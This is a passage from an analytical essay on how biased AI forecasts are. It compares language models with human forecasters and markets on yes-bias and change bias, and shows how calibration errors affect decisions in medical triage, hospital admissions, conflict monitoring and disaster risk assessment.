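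The square of an average gap can't be larger than the average squared gap. The model's average bias toward or away from "yes" was therefore at most √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. That rules out a bias as large as the 14 points that Spiro found for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a bias of 5 or 10 points is still possible.

Expected calibration error similarly limits the overall bias, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the bias but not in the calibration error. The limit is 4.3 points in either direction for the version of GPT-OSS-120B that Turtel and colleagues trained on the logarithmic score, compared with 11 for the original model. Training on resolved questions can therefore keep the overall bias small, at least on similar questions, though opposite biases on different subjects could still cancel.

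### Comparing systems with the no-change rule

Time series should offer a cleaner test of change bias, but only some have a natural null outcome. A world record or a central bank's interest rate often stays exactly the same, so the no-change rule gives a clear answer. The rule is less useful for a share price, which almost always moves. If the best guess for next month's price is today's price, the chance that it will be higher is about 50%, and a forecast of 50% doesn't show whether the forecaster expects a large or small change.

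In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four open models without search on a set of questions that included 520 time-series questions. They compared the models with an average of several statistical methods, one of which assumes that the latest value persists. This average had a Brier score of 0.174 after calibration, and combining it with the language models improved the score to 0.169. On the 95 questions from Yahoo Finance, the statistical average scored 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%.

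The models therefore added some information to the statistical forecasts. Across all 4,974 questions, which included some from markets and forecasting crowds, the best model on its own had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the calibrated outside forecasts. These comparisons measure accuracy and mix the no-change rule with other methods, so they can't show whether the models expected too much change.

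ForecastBench's regular rounds could supply that evidence. Researchers would select questions where the present state could plausibly continue and code them so that "yes" always means change. For each system, they would calculate the signed bias, fit a recalibration line and compare the system's Brier score with that of the no-change rule. For market questions, they would also compare the average forecast with the average price to see whether the system had added bias of its own. Four rounds contain 2,000 questions. If all were usable and independent, chance would typically move the observed share of changes by only about one percentage point.

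### Are people any less biased?

Human experts are a low standard in some respects. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected experts' political and economic forecasts over many years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. They could have done worse because they expected too much change, or because they expected the right amount of change in the wrong places.

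Prediction markets do better, though not on every subject. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied Manifold, where people bet play money and can open markets about their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. In 6,150 of these personal markets, the final price implied a 49.4% chance of "yes" on average, but only 45.0% resolved "yes". For markets about outside events, prices were only 0.9 percentage points too high on average. Among markets whose outcome still seemed uncertain, with final prices between 20% and 80%, prices were 9.4 points too high for personal markets and 1.2 points too high for outside events.

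The excess appeared as other people traded. Most markets opened at 50%. On the first day, human traders other than the market's creator lowered the price of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the price of personal goals by only 0.8 points. When the question named something the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, they lowered the price by 6.4 points, and those markets did not end up overpriced. A general bias towards yes would have raised those prices too. The traders seem to have been too hopeful about other people's plans, which is a different error from expecting too much change.

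ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Manifold. If Chen and colleagues' results hold for those questions, a system that copied Manifold's prices for outside events would have almost no bias on average.

Spiro's study allows a direct comparison of models and people on about 250 Metaculus questions. The next table combines the published figures for questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's launch, weighted by number of questions. It shows by how many percentage points the average forecast of "yes" was too high.

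| Subject | Questions | Three models | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 31 | +7.9 | +0.7 |
| Geopolitics | 109 | +7.4 | +4.5 |
| Health | 40 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Society | 46 | +16.7 | +9.8 |
| Technology | 24 | +24.9 | +14.0 |
| All five | 250 | +11.6 | +5.4 |

The models' bias was about twice the crowd's overall, and larger in every subject. The models saw only the title and background of each question, while the crowd could follow the news, so this isn't a fair comparison of judgement. The models tested are also older than the systems that now lead forecasting contests.

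People aren't always more accurate than language models. The prices in Google's internal market, for example, were further off on average than PaLM 2's answers to the original questions.

In a more recent example, an AI system gave the null outcome more probability than people did. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system, the market and superforecasters forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s, while the AI system's forecast fell below 90% before moving closer to the others. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one meeting isn't enough to tell whether the AI system gave "no change" too much probability or the superforecasters gave it too little.

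## What it means for AI-assisted risk assessment

Whether a bias of a few percentage points matters depends on what people do with the forecast. Someone who only wants to know whether a coup is likely can treat 2% and 6% as the same answer. An employer deciding whether to evacuate staff might keep them there at 2% and bring them home at 6%.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A simple rule for such decisions compares the cost of protection, C, with the loss it would prevent, L. If p is the probability of the event, the expected loss without protection is p × L. Protection is worth paying for when this is more than C, which means when

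p > C / L

If protection costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. The table shows the average cost of three wrong forecasts.

| True risk | Forecast | Decision | Expected cost | Expected cost of the best decision | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | Protect | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 3% | Do nothing | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 30% | Protect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The 30% forecast is the furthest from the truth but causes no waste, because protection was the right decision anyway. Under this rule, an error matters only if it moves the forecast across the threshold.

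A forecast that is too high can waste at most the price of protection, 1 unit in this example, while one that is too low can waste up to 19 units if the event was certain to happen. But low risks are much more common than high ones, so a model that overestimates risks can still waste more in total.

An error of a few percentage points matters most for rare events because it changes more people's decisions. A forecast of 6% instead of 2% changes the decision for anyone whose possible loss is between 17 and 50 times the cost of protection, while a forecast of 54% instead of 50% changes it only for those whose possible loss is between 1.85 and 2 times the cost.

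### When people stop acting on warnings

With a warning threshold of 5%, even a perfect forecaster gives many false alarms, because an event with a 5% risk doesn't happen 19 times out of 20. Forecasts that are too high add to these false alarms, and people may then ignore justified warnings too.

Suppose an aid agency monitors 100 districts and faces the same costs as before. The true risk of an attack is 2% in 90 of them and 8% in the other ten. A forecaster that gave the true risks would lead the agency to warn only the ten. A model that gave 6% for the 90 safer districts and 8% for the rest would lead it to warn all 100.

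Acting on every warning would cost the agency 100 units. Ignoring them all would cost 52 on average, and protecting only the ten riskier districts would cost 46. Since only 2.6% of the warnings would come true, a manager who knew the agency's threshold was 5% would be right to ignore them as a group, but this would leave the ten districts that needed protection without it.

### Health advice from a chatbot

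Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is one of the few kinds of risk judgement for which researchers have measured both false alarms and missed dangers. A patient who can safely stay at home is a close equivalent of "nothing happens", although triage is not quite forecasting.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, in January 2026, and within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of the tool on 60 patient scenarios. Three doctors determined how urgent each scenario was, and the researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms. The tool underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It also recommended a doctor's visit for nearly 65% of the non-urgent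 patients, who could have been cared for at home, according to Medical Economics.

These two rates don't show whether the tool leans towards alarm or reassurance, because a tool that made its mistakes at random would produce both missed dangers and false alarms. "Emergency" is the top of the scale and "non-urgent" is the bottom, so any mistake about an emergency counts as a missed danger and any mistake about a non-urgent case counts as a false alarm.

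The 52% is also less reliable than it looks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma attacks and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Across the 16 conditions, the tool underrated 33 of 64 cases.

Six other models answered one version of each of these four scenarios. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, they underrated 17% of the emergencies. When they answered in ordinary prose, they underrated 50%. But in every one of those supposed failures, the model advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring placed one level below going to the emergency department at once.

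A different fault in ChatGPT Health may be harder to correct. It was supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, but Mount Sinai's researchers found that these alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan. Making all the alerts more or less frequent would not fix this, because lower-risk users would still be more likely to see them.

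Newer models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on questions about breathing problems. Out of 150 answers, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in seven and overrated it in eight. Grok 4.1 underrated it in 20 and overrated it in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 50 answers about high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 11 times.

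### Hospital admissions

A much larger test used the records of real patients. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the details of 39,375 emergency cases at a hospital in Thessaloniki. They compared the models' answers about who needed admission with the doctors' decisions. The approximate error rates for three of the models were:

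| Model | Missed admissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 21% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Instant | More than 75% | 15% |

"Missed admissions" is the share of admitted patients whom the model would have sent home, and "false alarms" is the share of patients who were not admitted whom it would have admitted. Qwen leaned towards admission, and GPT-5 Instant leaned strongly towards sending people home. But all seven models, including GPT-5 Instant, tended to rate cases as more urgent than the doctors did. The same model can therefore overstate risk on one question and understate it on another about the same patients.

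The choice between Claude and Qwen depends on the relative harm of missed and unnecessary admissions. Suppose 30% of patients need admission, which roughly fits the published counts of Qwen's errors. For every 1,000 patients, Qwen would catch 12 admissions that Claude missed and add 133 unnecessary ones, or about 11 for each extra patient caught. Qwen is the better choice only if a missed admission does more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary one.

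If admission costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, neither model is good enough to send patients home on its own. About 12% of the patients Claude would send home would need admission, as would about 14% of those Qwen would send home. Those shares would have to be below 5% (1/20) to justify sending the patients home.

### Monitoring armed conflict

Language models used in conflict monitoring can bias the data before anyone makes a forecast. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, asked models to classify descriptions of violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Google's small Gemma 3 4B labelled up to 18% of battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. An aid agency that relied on these labels would count too many attacks on civilians, and any forecast based on that count could also be too high.

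Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 African conflict events. These classified 94% to 97% of the test events correctly, compared with 62% to 79% for the four general models, and showed no measurable overall bias towards either mistake. But a model with no overall bias can still be biased about particular groups. In Nigeria, the two trained models were 36.5% more likely to treat violence as legitimate when state forces were responsible than when other armed groups were, even in otherwise identical situations.

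Predictions of escalation can also be wrong in either direction. Nemkova found that one model always predicted escalation in some countries, while another never predicted it in others. An agency using the first model would get false alarms about places such as Myanmar, and one using the second would get no warning about Israel.

### Base rates and caps

Developers have several ways to reduce such errors, but the evidence for some of them is weak. Among prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, capping extreme forecasts had a correlation of 0.48 with score, and calculating base rates had a correlation of 0.38.

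Neither correlation shows that the practice caused the higher scores, since careful developers may also do better research and fix more bugs.

The pattern did not recur in the next survey, in spring 2026, when Metaculus found correlations with the score of −0.03 for capping and 0.02 for base rates. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the spring figures cover all the surveyed bots that answered at least 100 questions, not only prize winners. With about 40 bots, the spring survey could also have missed a true correlation of up to 0.3. None of its 33 features had a statistically significant relationship with the score after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests.

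The experimental evidence that base rates improve accuracy is also modest, since the small gain that Schoenegger and colleagues found may have been luck. Stating a good base rate is still sensible for rare events, because a user who sees that a forecast is many times the base rate can ask what evidence justifies the difference.

Capping helps in contests mainly because of how they score forecasts. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a bot that gives 0.1% to an event that happens scores about 300 points lower than one that gives 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the bot at 0.1% scores only about two points higher, so a 2% minimum gives up little to avoid a large loss.

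A lower limit on a model's forecasts can make them useless for risk assessment. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as protecting against it, protection is worth buying when the probability of disaster is above 1%. Forecasts that never go below 2% would then justify protection every time, however small the risk. Any lower limit therefore needs to be well below the probability at which the user would act.

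### Asking both ways and comparing with no change

Asking a model whether an event will happen, and then whether it will not happen, is a useful check for yes-bias. Averaging the two answers can also reduce the bias, but a plain average of percentages works badly for rare events.

Suppose the true risk of an event is 2% and the model triples the odds of whichever outcome the question names. The model puts the risk at 5.8% when asked whether the event will happen, but its answer implies a risk of 0.7% when asked whether the event will not happen. Averaging these two probabilities gives 3.2%, while averaging their log odds gives exactly 2%.

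This method doesn't remove hedging or the bias toward predicting change, and it can make good forecasts worse on average, as it did with PaLM 2's. It is perhaps most useful as a warning. If one wording puts the risk above the user's threshold and the other puts it below, the decision depends on how the question is worded.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the no-change rule beat most of the entries in an earlier contest to predict changes in conflict deaths. Those entries were mostly statistical and machine-learning models rather than language models.

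But the no-change rule can't predict a new war. In the data that Hegre and colleagues describe, 87% of monthly country records show no deaths from the type of violence being counted. A forecaster who always predicted zero would usually be right but would miss every outbreak of violence in a peaceful country.

### Recalibrating on past forecasts

Recalibration has better evidence. The developer fits the recalibration line to a model's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to correct new forecasts. Metaculus did this with bot forecasts from the first two contests of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains are very unlikely to be due to luck.

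An improvement of 0.016 implies fairly large corrections, typically about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016) up or down.

The correction has to be fitted to forecasts from the same model on the same kind of question. Suppose a model's forecasts on ordinary political questions are too close to 50%, and the fitted line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.5. Applying this line to rare disasters would turn a forecast of 6% into 1.6%, and any forecast below about 12% would fall under the 5% threshold.

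Lowering a model's disaster forecasts would be right if the model also overestimates the chance of disasters. It would be dangerous for a model like Claude Opus 4.5 in Nel's test, where events that the model gave less than a 10% chance happened 19% of the time, so those forecasts needed to be higher. If disasters are also rarer than the events in the past questions, the developer may need to adjust the odds for the new base rate.

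Learning the correction from a model's own record is better than applying a fixed push away from 50%. In Metaculus's spring survey, bots that used such a push tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), though this could be due to chance.

### The objection about rare disasters

If models usually overestimate the probability of events, the easiest remedy is to lower all their forecasts. The objection is that this would improve average scores but make the forecasts worse at warning of the events that do happen, which is the purpose of risk assessment.

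In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that most predicted catastrophes don't arrive and that assuming things will continue as they are is a reasonable default. That default fails when something has no close precedent. At the end of January 2020, Vox told readers that the new coronavirus would not become a deadly pandemic, and other outlets advised them to worry about flu instead. Zucker argues that people waited for proof when they should have acted on a probability. Nobody would think a 10% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth was too low to prepare for.

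A better score can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a government monitors 980 ordinary risks, each with a true chance of 1%, and 20 serious risks, each with a true chance of 10%. Protection again costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20. The model forecasts 4% for the ordinary risks and the correct 10% for the serious ones. An official then divides every forecast by four.

| | Forecast for 980 ordinary risks | Forecast for 20 serious risks | Avoidable part of the Brier score | Expected cost |
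|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 10% | 0.0009 | 216 |
| Divided by four | 1% | 2.5% | 0.0001 | 236 |

The new forecasts have a better Brier score because they are now exactly right for the ordinary risks, which the government would not have acted on either way. But all 20 serious risks have dropped below the threshold, so the government no longer protects against any of them.

Hegre and colleagues address a similar problem when scoring conflict forecasts. They compare forecasts with the actual number of deaths instead of its logarithm, partly to reward models that are "willing to inch up away from 0". They also ask for probabilities for a range of outcomes, because a single most likely number would hide a 1% chance of 120 deaths.

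### When past forecasts can and can't help

Recalibration avoids the objection when the record contains enough disasters of the relevant kind. Unlike a blanket reduction, it can raise forecasts as well as lower them. In the government's case, a long enough record would show that events given 4% happened 1% of the time and events given 10% happened 10% of the time. The fitted line would then lower the forecasts for ordinary risks and leave the forecasts for serious risks unchanged.

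A short record might not show this. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 serious risks leads to a disaster. If none does, a line fitted to the record would probably lower the serious forecasts too, even though they were correct.

The problem is worse for rarer events. Suppose a model gives a 3% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none of them happens. Even if 3% was exactly right for each, none would happen about one time in five. The record is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, but a correction fitted to it alone would push them towards zero.

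Successful warnings can also make a model's forecasts look too high. Suppose 100 places each have a 10% risk of a disaster without precautions, and a model correctly forecasts 10% for each. If half take precautions that work, about five disasters will happen instead of ten. Recalibration would then lower the next forecast to 5%, although the risk without precautions is still 10%. To avoid this, the developer needs to record who acted on each warning and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

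Recalibration also can't correct for an event that has no precedent, and its corrections may not carry over when a developer replaces the model. A partial solution is to use smaller, more common events of the same type. For example, a health agency could check the model's forecasts of several hundred local outbreaks and use the results to correct the model's forecasts of epidemics. This assumes that the model makes the same kind of error about both, and for the largest disasters there may never be enough cases to check.
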